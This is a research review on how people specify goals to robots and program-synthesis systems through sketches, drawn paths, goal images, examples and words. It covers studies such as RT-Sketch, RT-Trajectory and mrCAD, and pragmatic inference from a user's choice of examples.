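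The eight new participants made 24 attempts and received 87 questions, or about 3.6 per attempt, including questions that came up when they revised a sketch. Multiple-choice questions were the most common. Some attempts needed five or six questions, while others needed almost none. Participants judged two of the final results misaligned with what they wanted, and both involved physical movement such as bouncing or collisions. In 19 attempts, they said the result was closer to their intention than the first version. Most found the questions helpful, though some thought entering numbers interrupted the flow of sketching. The model sometimes didn't ask about ambiguities that seemed obvious to the user because it had missed them.

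In the third stage, users could also correct the animation by drawing on it. If the Earth should have moved around its orbit but didn't, the user could pick a frame, draw an arrow along the orbit and have the model change that part of the code. The eight participants produced 12 edited videos and made 55 corrections, 36 of them by sketching. They mostly drew changes to paths, sizes and directions, and typed changes to timing, such as "loop twice". For 10 of the 12 videos, participants said the parts they hadn't tried to change stayed the same. Requests like "make this look more natural" didn't work.

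The fall from five failures to two could easily be chance, so it is weak evidence that asking questions helps. If the questions made no difference and all the attempts were independent, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would still turn up about 40% of the time. The attempts also weren't fully independent, since each person made three.

The second stage also had no control group using the same system without the questions. Because the participants and the subjects of their animations had changed since the first stage, the study can't separate the effect of the questions from the effects of those changes. Nobody described their animation only in words, so the study doesn't show whether sketching worked better than typing would have. The participants were mostly students with some experience of graphics or video, and the animations were short. Complete beginners, or professionals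 who care about exact angles, might have had more trouble.

### How well models read diagrams

SketchDynamics had no answer key, because only the participants knew what they wanted. Benchmarks measure accuracy more precisely by using diagrams with known answers. For *SketchJudge*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,015 hand-drawn answers to 300 questions about geometry, physics, charts and flowcharts. They showed 16 models, all from 2025 or earlier, each drawn answer with its question and a clean correct diagram, and asked whether the drawn answer was right.

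The best model, GPT-5, graded 78.4% of the answers correctly. Three people without expert knowledge averaged 83.3% on a sample of 160. Most of the open models scored between 53% and 69%, compared with the 54% a model would get by marking every answer as wrong. GPT-5 also scored lower than the human graders at naming the type of error, with 61 out of 100 to their 66.

The models' mistakes show how hard it is to decide which features of a drawing matter. A grader has to overlook an uneven line but notice a missing label. Of the two small models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B was far too strict and rejected many correct drawings, while Gemma-3-4B tended to accept diagrams that looked plausible but were wrong. GPT-5 was more balanced but still made both kinds of mistakes. Newer models would probably score higher.

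In *Perception Before Simulation*, Möltner, Manzl and colleagues (2026) tested a modern version of ASSIST's task. In 115 tasks, they gave models labelled sketches of pendulums, springs, beams and other mechanical systems, and had them write code for a simulator. To succeed, the code had to run and match the correct system's structure, numbers and motion.

In an August 2026 test, Claude Opus 5 solved all 115 tasks from written descriptions and 91 of them (79.1%) from sketches alone. In another setup, each of twelve open models described the sketches, and the same separate model wrote the code. The code-writing model succeeded on 94.8% of the tasks when it received the original written descriptions, but on an average of only 48.0% when it received the open models' descriptions of the sketches. The average was 78.2% when the open models received the written description along with the sketch.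 The later steps were the same in each case, so the difference came from how well the models read the drawings.

With sketches alone, the system chose all the simulator components it needed in 98.1% of runs and produced code that ran in 91.6%. But the structure was right in only 68.3% of runs, and both the structure and the numbers were right in 48.1%. The open models usually detected the spring but often misread what it was attached to or how stiff it was.

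A fixed list of symbols still proved useful. Before describing a sketch, each open model had to pick the elements in it from a list of eleven, such as "point mass" or "revolute joint", with a note on how each one looks. Without this step, the success rate of Qwen3-VL-32B, the best of the twelve, fell from 76.5% to 37.4%. Möltner and colleagues also settled one of ASSIST's old problems with a rule that a small circle at a hinge counts as a spherical joint, which can turn in any direction, only if the sketch labels it as one.

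These sketches were easier to interpret than most engineers' drawings would be. A computer drew the 115 main sketches in a hand-drawn style and included everything needed to build the simulation, because missing or ambiguous information would have made the results hard to judge. The researchers also had three people each draw the same eight systems by hand. Qwen3-VL-32B solved 8, 6 and 7 of these drawings, compared with 7 of the computer-drawn versions. The handwriting didn't seem to cause much trouble, though the sample is small, and two of the sets were copies of the third, which the researchers had used while developing the system. The hand-drawn sketches also kept the same values, so they tested whether the model could read handwriting but not whether it could work out what a person had left out.

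## When does a drawing or an example state a goal better than words?

Instead of drawing, the man with the dinner table could have told the robot, "Set a place for dinner." That takes two seconds, and the robot wouldn't have to guess what the circles are. A sketch is worth drawing only if it conveys something the sentence doesn't. The best way to find out whether it does is to give similar machines, or people, the same task in several forms.

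### One robot, three kinds of goal

Researchers can compare ways of stating a goal fairly cleanly with robots, by training several versions on the same recordings and changing only the form of the goal. *RT-Sketch* (Sundaresan, Vuong and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison, and also starts with a dinner table. A request to put out the utensils, the napkin and the plate doesn't specify where the fork goes, and adding measurements soon becomes tedious. A goal image, a photograph of the finished scene, specifies every distance at once. But somebody has to arrange the scene before taking the photograph, which also includes the lighting, the tabletop and every unrelated object in view.

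The researchers had about 80,000 recordings of robots that people had steered by remote control through kitchen and office tasks. To train a robot on sketches, they needed a drawing of how each recording ended. That was too many to draw by hand, so they drew 500, used them to tune a network that already turned photographs into line drawings, and had the network draw the rest. They then trained a policy, a program that turns camera images and a goal into movements of the arm. They compared it with RT-1, which takes written instructions, and with a version that takes goal images. All three learned from the same recordings.

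The tests covered six skills, with 15 arrangements of objects for each. The table gives the average distance, in pixels, between where an object ended up and where it belonged, so lower is better. Sixty-two people also watched videos of the robots and rated on a seven-point scale how well the result matched the goal.

| Test | Words | Sketch | Goal image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move one object near another | 5.43 | 3.49 | 3.89 |
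| Pick an object from a drawer | 5.69 | 4.77 | 4.74 |
| Open a drawer | 4.51 | 3.34 | 4.98 |
| Close a drawer | 2.69 | 3.02 | 3.71 |
| Knock a can over | 7.39 | 5.36 | 5.63 |
| Stand a can upright | 7.84 | 5.08 | 4.18 |
| Move an object, with distractors on the table | not tested | 4.78 | 7.95 |
| Ambiguous instructions | 8.03 | 4.45 | not tested |

In ordinary scenes, the form of the goal made little difference to the ratings, except when the robot had to stand a can upright. Sketches helped most in the last two tests.

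In the test with distractors, the researchers put five to nine unrelated objects on the table. The policy given the goal image often picked up the wrong object, put it down and picked it up again. It retried so much that the researchers counted 67% of its runs as failures, compared with 13% for the policy given the sketch. They think this happened because the policy was matching the photograph down to the pixel. The policy given the sketch mostly left undrawn objects alone, which was correct in this test but would leave the man's letters on the table.

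Some of the instructions in the ambiguous set really were ambiguous, such as "move apple near orange" when there were several oranges. Others, such as "move left apple near orange", are clear to a person, but RT-1's training had not covered words like "left". One told the robot to "complete the rainbow". The gap between 8.03 and 4.45 therefore reflects both ambiguous instructions and instructions that RT-1 had never learned to follow. Better language training fixes the second problem, and a current policy would probably find the left apple. But it can't determine which of three oranges someone means if the person hasn't specified one.

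### Why the cans stayed on their sides

Words did better when the robot had to stand a can upright. RT-1, given words, usually turned the can the right way up but put it in the wrong place. The policies given a sketch or a goal image moved the can to roughly the right place but left it on its side. The table includes only position, so the sketch scores better than words on a task it essentially failed. The raters noticed the failure, which is a good reason to have people look at the results.

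A likely reason is that the instruction names the one property that matters. The sketch and the photograph show an upright can, but they also show its position, its size and the edge of the table, and nothing marks the orientation as the point of the task. This can't be the whole explanation, since both policies could knock a can over when the picture showed it lying down. Knocking a can over may be an easier movement.

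Most of the test sketches came from one person, so Sundaresan and colleagues also had six others make 30 sketches. The robot did about as well with these. But the six people traced their sketches over photographs of the finished scene, so the test shows only that the policy can cope with different people's lines. The man has no photograph of his finished dinner table to trace, and the test doesn't show whether people would put the objects in the right places without one.

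The robot had more trouble following sketches that weren't traced. When the researchers' annotator drew on a blank canvas with the photograph beside it, the error for moving one object near another rose from 3.49 pixels to 7.21, and the raters' scores fell from nearly 7 to around 4. This comparison included only five trials of each skill, but it suggests that much of the sketches' precision came from tracing.

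### Drawing the movement instead of the result

People can also draw how the robot should move. In *RT-Trajectory* (Gu, Kirmani and colleagues, 2023), the user draws a curve on the robot's camera image to show the gripper's path, with circles where the gripper should close and open. The man would draw a line from the fork in the drawer to a spot beside the plate, and he wouldn't have to draw the plate.

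This method needs no hand-drawn training data. Each of the roughly 73,000 training recordings already contained the gripper's position at every moment, so software could draw the curves. The researchers tested the robot on seven skills it had not been trained on, including folding a towel, turning a swivel chair and picking something up from a chair.

| Form of the goal | Success on new skills |
|---|---|
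| Words (RT-2, which also trained on data from the internet) | 11% |
| Words (RT-1) | 17% |
| Goal image | 26% |
| Drawn path | 50% |
| Drawn path with heights | 67% |

Gu and colleagues use the towel to explain the gap. Folding it takes much the same arm movement as picking something up and putting it down elsewhere, which the robot had practised thousands of times. The policies that took instructions had not been trained on the word "fold", but the curve for folding resembled curves used in training. Adding heights to the drawing helped because a flat drawing doesn't show how far down the gripper should reach, and at the wrong height the robot misses the object on the chair.

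The drawn path also makes the task easier because the person does part of the robot's job. Someone who draws the path for folding a towel has already worked out how to fold it, while a robot told to "fold the towel" has to work that out itself. The comparison therefore shows that a robot can follow a new path more easily than a new verbal instruction, but not that it better understands what the person wants.

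A path also goes out of date quickly. If the towel moves to the other end of the table, the sentence still applies, but the curve leads to an empty spot. Even if the towel stays in place, the curve doesn't show which parts of the route matter. Someone might draw a detour to avoid a fragile vase and not care about the rest of the path, but the policy is meant to follow the whole path equally closely. Gu and colleagues suggest letting users mark the parts that must be followed closely.

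A sketch of the result and a sketch of the movement therefore suit different tasks. For the dinner table, the man cares where things end up and not how the arm gets there. For wiping the table or stirring a sauce, the final scene may look almost the same as the first, and he wants the movement itself.

### What has changed since 2024

RT-Sketch and RT-Trajectory each needed a policy trained on one kind of drawing. Large vision-language models can now interpret some marks without such training. *Robotic Visual Instruction* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2025) uses a small set of symbols that people draw on the camera picture. A circle marks the object to pick up, an arrow shows where it goes, and the colour gives the order of the steps, green for the first and blue for the second. A model turns the drawing into a written plan and code, while a separate detector finds the exact ends of the arrows.

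On eight tasks with real robots, this system succeeded 87.5% of the time with a tuned model and 82.5% with GPT-4o. CoPa, the better of two systems that took written instructions, succeeded 45% of the time. On a task where the robot had to follow a particular path, both systems that relied on words failed every time, while the one using drawings succeeded in 60 to 70% of trials.

These systems differed in much more than the form of the goal, so the results can't be credited to drawings alone. The study also tested Octo, a policy that accepts either words or goal images, on three simulated tasks. It succeeded in 4 of 30 trials with goal images and 1 of 30 with words. This compares the two forms on the same policy, but the numbers are too small to prove much.

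Li, Gong and colleagues also tested whether models read neat drawings more easily. On average they did, but the effect varied by model. With tidy circles and triangular arrowheads, GPT-4o's score rose from 57% to 97%, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 70% to 53% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 97% to 90%. All three models are now old, but advice about how to draw may still apply only to the model it was tested on.

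Some newer policies accept both words and drawings, which makes the comparison fairer. In *MolmoAct*, Lee, Duan and colleagues (2025) put a clean bowl and a dirty bowl in front of a robot and told it to pick up "the bowl". The model predicted a path to one of them and showed it on the camera picture. A person then tried to redirect the robot to the other bowl, either by drawing a new line or by explaining in words. The line worked 75% of the time, 33 percentage points more often than the words. The test covered one task, with 15 trials for each method, and people had to choose wording that differed from the training instructions. "The dirty bowl" ought to be as clear as a line, so the gap mostly reflects how well the robot understood language.

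By 2026, some systems accepted a single point in place of a drawing. *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026) describes a policy that accepts subtasks, small movements, gripper paths or coordinates. Someone can tell it to pick up the object at a certain point in the picture, which helps with several similar objects or when the robot can't identify the object by name. In *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies by Steering Them* (2026), a person clicks on the object or its destination.

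A click shows which orange the person means and adds almost no unintended information. But it doesn't show what to do with the orange, and software still has to interpret the click. The system in *Unlocking Hidden Skills* turns the clicked pixel into a position in the room by finding where the camera's line of sight through that pixel meets the table. This works well for a flat object, but if someone clicks on the rim of a tall glass seen from the side, the line meets the table behind the glass.

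### Goal images that nobody photographed

Goal images have changed more than sketches. People no longer have to arrange the finished scene and photograph it, because an image model can generate a picture of the result from the current camera image and a written instruction. *Goal Images Are Control Targets* (2026) describes this as the standard method and cites earlier work in which a goal image together with words led to more successes than words alone.

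A picture generated from an instruction can't contain more of the person's intent than the instruction did. If someone asks for "a glass by the plate", the image model has to put a particular glass in a particular place, and it fills in these details from its prior. The robot then treats them as if the person had chosen them. The picture can still help the robot, because it turns a vague phrase into a definite target that the arm can reach. It could also help the person, if they check it before the robot moves.

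When the picture is wrong, the robot starts with the wrong goal. *Goal Images Are Control Targets* therefore judges pictures by whether the robot succeeds with them, not by how good they look. A useful picture shows the right object in the right place and changes nothing else. If a beautiful picture shows the vase two inches from where it really is, the robot may move the vase to match.

### Drawings and words between people

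Words work poorly in these experiments partly because the robots have a limited ability to interpret language. Two studies avoid this problem by having people interpret the instructions.

In *mrCAD*, McCarthy, Vaduguru and colleagues (2025) paired up strangers online. One, the designer, could see a target made of lines, arcs and circles. The other, the maker, had to reproduce it in a drawing program from the designer's instructions. Depending on the condition, designers could write, draw or do both. Every condition used the same 100 designs, and pairs had three rounds to get each one right. Pairs limited to writing were considerably less accurate than those who could draw, while pairs limited to drawing did about as well as those who could do both.

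This is a strong result for drawing, but the task favoured it. The target was itself a line drawing, and the designers who wrote could use only 200 characters per message. Few people could describe a flower made of eleven arcs in 200 characters.

Words became more useful once the maker had produced a first attempt. In the larger, later collection of games, where people could write or draw freely, 96.6% of the opening instructions included a drawing. In later rounds, drawing alone and writing alone were about equally common. People who could only draw often redrew the entire design to change a small part of it, because a single new line might mean "add this" or "move that line here". A short written instruction, such as "Move the shape as shown", removes that ambiguity.

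*Communicating Natural Programs to Humans and Machines* (Acquaviva, Pu and colleagues, 2021) used 400 puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). These puzzles are closer to the column of initials, because the goal is a rule. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. One participant saw the examples and described the rule in writing, and another received only that description and the new grid.

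For 354 of the 400 puzzles (88%), at least one person built the right grid from somebody's description alone. So words can express nearly all of these rules, even though the puzzles were designed to be given by example. But this counts a puzzle as solved if any attempt worked, and there were often several. On average, people who had only a description built the right grid about half the time. The people who wrote the descriptions had seen the examples, and when they had to build the grid themselves, they got it right about 75% of the time. It may also have helped them that they could read earlier descriptions that had passed this check. Still, the drop from 75% to 50% gives a rough idea of how much is lost when someone who has understood a rule tries to put it into words.

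In a sample of 532 phrases from the descriptions, remarks about what to look for and ways of checking the result were each about as common as the steps. People also restated steps in different words. The writers seem to have expected the reader to misunderstand, so they included checks that the original examples would already have provided.

In these two studies, people conveyed shapes better by drawing and could usually find some way to put a rule into words. A third study, *Show or Tell?* (2020), had people teach a partner which objects were valuable, either by demonstrating or by chatting. Demonstrations still worked when the teacher and the learner couldn't see the same things, but words were more precise when they worked. Many of the teachers who chatted named the most valuable objects right away ("pink circles") but mentioned only later, or never, that triangles were worthless.

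In *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023), software agents had to develop their own ways of teaching. Demonstrations worked better on easy tasks, and language worked better as the tasks became harder.

### Adding an example to a description

Programmers can usually combine words and examples. In *Multi-modal Synthesis of Regular Expressions*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) looked at how people on online forums ask for regular expressions, which are patterns for finding text. Most described the task in words, then clarified ambiguities with examples of text that should and shouldn't match.

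Language models also do better with both a description and examples. *The First Prompt Counts the Most!* (2024) compared the two on the same programming tasks. GPT-4o-mini, the best model in the test, failed to write more than 40% of the functions it could write from a description when it was given examples instead. But models could write some functions from examples that they couldn't write from a description, and giving them both helped a great deal. In *GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis* (2025), GPT-4o solved 13 tasks from descriptions alone and 18 when it also had examples.

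In *DatalogBench*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test with newer models. Datalog is a language for asking questions about tables of facts. For instance, given a table of direct flights, a short Datalog program can find every pair of cities connected by one or more flights. Older tools for writing such programs took only examples, so the user would have had to list all the connected pairs for a small map, which is most of the work the program was supposed to save.

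The test had 136 tasks and six models, including GPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each model received a question in English and the names and types of the tables, with or without one worked example. The researchers ran the resulting programs on other data and counted a program as correct only if all its results were right. Including the example raised the share of correct programs by about six percentage points, while describing each table in words added little. The best score was 75.7%.

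An example may help by more than six points on ordinary requests. The researchers had revised the questions until each one, together with its tables, had a single intended answer, so the example had little ambiguity left to remove. Most people don't edit their requests for a program this carefully.

An example is also useful as a test. The researchers let two of the models work as coding agents, which wrote a program, tested it on the example and revised it if the result was wrong. The better agent got 86.8% of the tasks right. Much of the improvement came from repairing programs that wouldn't run. Both agents also wrote some programs that passed the test on the example but generalized wrongly to new data.

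The ARC study had found an extreme version of this. Acquaviva and colleagues gave 183 of the puzzles to a program that searched for solutions in a specially designed language. It solved at most one puzzle from words alone and 18 from examples alone. With both, it solved 22 after extra training on made-up descriptions and 16 without it. The words could only suggest where to search, while the examples let the program reject wrong answers. Current models understand descriptions far better, but they still can't test a program against a sentence as easily as against an example.

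### How one form fills the gaps in another

Combining words, drawings and examples works because they tend to be ambiguous about different things. Words can name the property that matters and state exceptions. A drawing specifies a layout, and an example specifies a format that would be awkward to describe.

Suppose the man gives the robot his sketch and adds, "The rectangle is a place mat. Clear away the letters, and move the vase if it's in the way." The sketch alone could be read in 576 ways. The first sentence settles the rectangle, which had two readings, and the second settles the letters and the vase, which had three each. That leaves 576 ÷ (2 × 3 × 3) = 32 ways to read the sketch. If he then clicks on a dinner fork in the robot's camera picture, the number of tines in his drawing no longer matters, and 16 ways are left.

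Suppose someone is expecting guests and wants a name card at each place. They could explain that the card should have the first name, a space, the first letter of the surname and a full stop, but it's easier to write "Ada L." for Ada Lovelace and add a few words about how to handle surnames like van Beethoven.

Two forms can also contradict each other. If the man writes "fork on the left" and draws it on the right, the robot has a reason to ask which he meant. With only the drawing, it could not detect his mistake. This advantage disappears if the system always follows one form over the other without asking.

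Stating a goal in another form, like adding another example, helps only if it addresses something still in doubt. Ten photographs of a clear table wouldn't show whether the man wants the letters gone or just moved them to take the pictures, but he could say which while he draws.

### What each form tends to leave out and add

Gu and colleagues rank the forms by how much they specify. Words underspecify the final scene, because many scenes would satisfy "pick up the can". A goal image overspecifies it, and a video overspecifies every moment leading up to it. The table extends this comparison to the other forms. These are tendencies, and a careful person can avoid many of them.

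| Form | Often underspecifies | Often overspecifies |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Exact positions, distances and shapes; which of several similar objects; anything too familiar to mention | Details mentioned in passing, such as "the blue cup" when any cup would do |
| Input-output examples | Which property of the input matters; exceptions and rare cases | Accidental features of the sample, such as a first name with three letters |
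| Demonstrations | The reason for each choice; conditions the person checked silently; when to stop; which values will change | The order of the steps; the route; that day's values; detours and slips |
| Sketches of the result | What each mark stands for; what to do with objects that aren't drawn; alternatives and exceptions; the order of the steps | The number of objects; their proportions; the exact gaps between them |
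| Drawn paths | The purpose of the movement; height; how to turn the gripper; which parts of the route matter | The route; the positions of objects on the day of the drawing |
| Goal images | Which of the visible details matter; how to get there; other results that would be just as good | Lighting, background and unrelated objects; the exact position and appearance of everything in view |

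## Do people choose examples and drawings that show what they mean?

So far, this report has considered only what an example rules out, but people also choose which example to give. If someone scrolls past Ada Lovelace and Max Planck to type "LB" beside Ludwig van Beethoven, she probably has a reason for starting there. Software that takes her choice into account can learn more from the same example.

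People make this kind of inference about each other all the time. If a host says that some guests have arrived, we assume others haven't, because otherwise she would have said "all". The philosopher Paul Grice made this reasoning famous, and in 2012 Michael Frank and Noah Goodman turned it into a calculation called the rational speech acts model.

### The calculation

In programming by example, this model's speaker is the user and its listener is the software. Suppose the user wants one of three rules for initials and will fill in one of three names. The software has both lists and initially treats the rules as equally likely.

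1. A literal listener divides its belief equally among the rules that fit the example:

   L₀(rule | example) = 1 ÷ (number of rules that fit the example), or 0 if the rule doesn't fit

2. A speaker favours examples that would lead the literal listener to her rule:

   S₁(example | rule) = L₀(rule | example) ÷ (the sum of L₀(rule | example) over all the examples she could give)

3. A pragmatic listener works backwards from the speaker's choice:

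   L₁(rule | example) = S₁(example | rule) ÷ (the sum of S₁(example | rule) over all the rules)

If a speaker wants all the capitals, the literal listener would give her rule a probability of 1/3 after seeing "AL", which fits three rules, and 1/2 after seeing either "LB" for Beethoven or "JSB" for Bach, which fit two each. These three probabilities add up to 4/3, and dividing each by 4/3 gives the middle row of the table.

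| Rule the speaker wants | Picks Ada Lovelace | Picks Ludwig van Beethoven | Picks Johann Sebastian Bach |
|---|---|---|---|
| First letter of each word | 18% (AL) | 55% (LvB) | 27% (JSB) |
| All capitals | 25% (AL) | 37.5% (LB) | 37.5% (JSB) |
| First letters of first and last words | 18% (AL) | 27% (LB) | 55% (JB) |

Suppose the software receives "LB" for Beethoven. The literal listener gives "all capitals" and "first and last words" 50% each. The pragmatic listener puts "all capitals" at 58%, because someone who wanted that rule would choose this example 37.5% of the time, compared with 27% for someone who wanted the first and last words. The second person would more likely have picked Bach, where "JB" fits no other rule. "AL" fits all three rules, but it still raises "all capitals" from 33% to 41%, since people who wanted either of the other rules had a better example.

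These shifts are small because the speaker in this model often chooses a second-best example. If we raise each L₀ to the fourth power in step 2, she chooses the best one much more reliably, and the probability of "all capitals" given "LB" is then 89%.

The calculation assumes that she knows which rules the software is considering and can choose any row. If she was just working down the column and Beethoven came first, her choice is no evidence about the rule, and the odds should have stayed even.

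### Programs that expect a helpful user

Pu, Ellis and colleagues (2020) tested this reasoning in *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication*, using a small language that could express 17,976 patterns of chickens, pigs and pebbles on a 7 × 7 grid. Forty-eight people recruited online had to place a few symbols on an empty grid to get two robots to reproduce ten patterns. One robot was a literal listener and the other a pragmatic one, and each displayed its best guess after every symbol.

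People needed 2.8 fewer symbols per pattern on average with the pragmatic robot than with the literal one, and 77% found the pragmatic robot easier to work with. With the literal robot, they had to put pebbles around a pattern to show where it ended. The pragmatic robot could often infer the size from opposite corners, because someone who wanted a bigger pattern would have marked corners further out.

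This is good evidence that the method saves effort, but not that it prevents wrong generalizations. The participants could see the whole target pattern and the robot's latest guess, so they noticed every mistake immediately. Pu and colleagues also compared the pragmatic robot with one that used a handmade prior favouring simple patterns. The pragmatic robot needed 3.34 symbols on average, and the other needed 3.80. However, the symbols in that test came from a simulated user that chose them exactly as the pragmatic robot expected.

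The exact calculation has to consider every program and every example the user might have given, which is impossible for a language with 10^30 programs. Later work therefore looked for shortcuts:

- Vaduguru, Ellis and Pu (2022), in *Efficient Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Informative Specifications*, reasoned about each part of a program separately. With examples from real people, this worked better than the exact calculation, perhaps because people also think about one part at a time.
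- Pu, Vaduguru and colleagues (2024), in *Amortizing Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Rankings*, ran the exact calculation in advance and condensed the results into a single ranking of all the programs. This was orders of magnitude faster, and still more accurate with people than a literal system. They proved that nothing is lost when the user gives only one example.
- *Generating Pragmatic Examples to Train Neural Program Synthesizers* (2023) extended the approach to regular expressions by training a neural network on examples that a simulated speaker had picked to be informative.

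The same idea can help a language model interpret a written request. In *Pragmatic Reasoning Improves LLM Code Generation* (Cao, Apel and colleagues, 2025), a model writes ten programs for a request, then writes the request that a user would probably have made for each one. The method then compares the programs in pairs. For each program, it measures how much better the user's actual request supports it than the request written for the other program does, and it prefers the program with the larger margin. The final score also takes into account how plausible each program is across all the requests. The method had the best average accuracy of four ranking methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, though all the models are now old. Cao and colleagues mention that an earlier attempt to use such reasoning for spreadsheet formulas had negative results.

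### Showing and doing

All of this depends on whether people choose informative examples. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) point out that someone teaching "even numbers" could give 2, 2 and 2 or 2, 18 and 202. Both sets are correct and equally likely to be drawn at random, but a learner given the first would probably think the rule was "the number 2".

Two experiments with about 60 people each tested whether people teach this way with actions. In the first, participants moved through a grid with three possible goals. Some were paid for reaching the right goal, and others according to how well a partner could use their route to find it. The second group more often took a route that distinguished the goal from the other goals, on an average of 1.82 of 3 trials compared with 1.05.

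In the second experiment, the grid had orange, purple and cyan tiles, and each colour was either safe or lost the player points. People who were just doing the task took an efficient route. People demonstrating it went out of their way to step on different safe colours, and some walked back and forth over them. Demonstrators returned to a square they had already visited 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for people just doing the task. A standard learning program that was not designed to account for teaching also inferred the values of the colours better from the demonstrators' routes.

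A robot that treated these detours as part of the task would learn to walk in circles. But a program that removes detours from recordings, as some now do, would delete what people added to explain the rule. In later work, Ho, Cushman and colleagues argue that pauses, repetitions and exaggerations can convey this extra meaning only when both sides understand that the action is a demonstration.

### How much detail people put in a drawing

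Fan, Hawkins and colleagues (2019), in *Pragmatic inference and visual abstraction enable contextual flexibility during visual communication*, found that people also adjust their drawings to what the viewer needs. They paired up 192 people online and showed both partners the same four pictures. One partner drew one of the objects, and the other had to pick it out. Sometimes the four objects were all of one kind, such as four birds, and sometimes they were a bird, a car, a chair and a dog.

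| | Four objects of one kind | Four different kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Average drawing time | 30.3 seconds | 13.7 seconds |
| Share of the canvas covered in ink | 5.4% | 4.2% |
| Partner picked the right object | 87.9% | 99.7% |
| Strangers picked the right object out of all 32 | 54.2% | 37.5% |

When a drawing only had to show that the object was a bird, people drew it quickly, and their partners almost never made a mistake. The last row shows the results for 112 other people, who saw the drawings without knowing which four objects the pair had been looking at. They did much worse, especially with the quick drawings. Software that receives a sketch without its context lacks the same information.

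Fan and colleagues then built a model of the person drawing. It scores a sketch by how much it resembles the object and how likely a viewer would be to choose that object from the four, then subtracts a penalty for drawing time. The model gave the higher score to the sketch that suited the context about 60% of the time. Without either the penalty or the comparison with the other three objects, it did no better than chance.

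So a missing detail can be informative. Suppose the man with the dinner table and his robot are both looking at a shelf of tumblers and wine glasses, and he draws an unlabeled circle. He could easily have written "wine" beside it, so he probably doesn't mind which kind of glass he gets. But if he made the sketch on the sofa and had forgotten about the wine glasses, the robot shouldn't conclude anything from the missing word.

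### When nobody is teaching

A system can mistake a teacher for someone who is just doing the task, or the reverse. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which mistake is worse.

In one example, a robot knows that walking on the pavement is allowed and watches a person walk to a goal to work out whether walking on the grass is allowed too. If it is, someone who is just walking is equally likely to take either route, but a teacher will always cross the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts with even odds and sees the person take the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes the person is just walking, becomes two-thirds sure that grass is forbidden. A robot that assumes the person is teaching becomes certain. If the person was only walking home, that certainty is unjustified, and the robot no longer has a reason to ask whether grass is allowed.

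Milli and Dragan proved that this isn't peculiar to lawns. Whenever the person and the robot share the same goal, the four combinations rank as follows, from best to worst (with ties possible):

1. A teacher with a robot that expects one. This robot is designed to respond as well as possible to a teacher, so no other robot can do better with one.
2. A teacher with a literal robot. The teacher adapts the demonstration to help a literal robot, so it learns at least as much as from someone who isn't teaching.
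3. A doer with a literal robot. This robot is designed to respond as well as possible to a doer.
4. A doer with a robot that expects a teacher.

The two mistakes are second and fourth on the list. A robot that takes a teacher's demonstration literally misses some of the hints but still has a good demonstration to learn from. A robot that wrongly expects a teacher acts on hints that nobody gave.

The proof assumes that people behave as the model predicts, so Milli and Dragan also tested both robots on the coloured-tile routes that Ho and colleagues had collected. Even when people had been asked to teach, the robot designed to treat their routes as teaching did slightly worse than the literal one, though the difference could be due to chance. One reason is that only 70.0% of these people fitted the teaching model better than the doing model. But in simulations, a similar mixture lowered this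 robot's accuracy only to 90%, which would still have left it ahead of the literal one, so people must also have differed from the model in ways that the researchers didn't identify.

An obvious remedy is to allow for both possibilities. In the initials example, if there is a 50% chance that the user was just working down the column, the system should give "all capitals" a probability of 54% after seeing "LB", instead of 58%. Milli and Dragan tried a similar mixture, which predicted people's movements much better but didn't make the robot any better at inferring the goal. They show that a model can improve its predictions for actions whose purpose was already clear while getting worse on the ambiguous ones, which are the only ones where better predictions would help the robot infer the goal.

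*From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026), a review of how people correct software that outlines objects in images, likewise warns that assuming people chose their examples to teach isn't automatically better than treating the examples as ordinary samples.

It is fairly safe to assume that people choose examples that show what they mean when they know a machine is learning from them, can see what it has learned so far, and had other examples to choose from. The people placing chickens and pigs met all three conditions. Someone who presses "record" to teach an agent knows it is learning, but usually can't see what it got wrong until afterwards. A log of ordinary office work meets none of the conditions, so a system shouldn't treat the order of the steps, or a missing step, as a hint about what the person wanted.

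### Typical cases, slips and things that never vary

Even people who are trying to teach may choose poor examples. For *What Makes a Good Example?*, Qiu, Leong and LaTourrette (2026) asked 24 adults to teach someone to recognize three species of imaginary aliens. Each species ranged gradually from one extreme form to another. When people could show only one alien, they most often chose the one in the middle (26.4% of trials), followed by the two extremes (12.5% each). Overall, these single choices were not reliably closer to the middle than random picks would have been. With two examples, people tended to choose the two extremes, and with three they added the middle.

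That is sensible teaching, but the task made it easy because all the aliens were on the screen and nobody had to think of an unusual one. A person with a thousand names in a spreadsheet may not remember that any of them contain "van", and a typical name like Ada Lovelace fits every rule, so it doesn't show which one the person means. The participants also couldn't show an alien from outside the species, which would have helped to mark the species' limits. Vaithilingam, Pu and Glassman (2023), in *The Usability of Pragmatic Communication in Regular Expression Synthesis*, note that most earlier systems relied on users to add such negative examples.

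People can also keep something constant across their examples without noticing. *Can Humans Teach Machines to Code?* (Hocquette, Langer and colleagues, 2026) questions the common assumption that people can supply good enough examples. One of the concepts it uses is finding the largest number in a list. Someone might teach this with 1, 2, 3 and then 4, 7, 9, because people often write numbers in order, but both lists also fit "take the last number". A pragmatic listener could make this worse by assuming that the user would have shuffled the numbers to teach "largest", and so taking the ascending order as evidence for "last".

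Careless mistakes cause a similar problem. Suppose someone who wants all the capitals skips Bach's middle name and types "JB". Only "first letters of first and last words" fits, so both listeners give the wrong rule a probability of 1. A system could tolerate such mistakes by leaving a small probability on rules that an example contradicts, so that later examples could make those rules likely again.

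Language models may be better than people at choosing examples. *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (2026) had models choose which links in a network to reveal to a learner, and most of the models came close to an ideal teacher who works out what the learner doesn't know yet. A model could suggest examples to a user in the same way, but the user would still have to fill in the answers.

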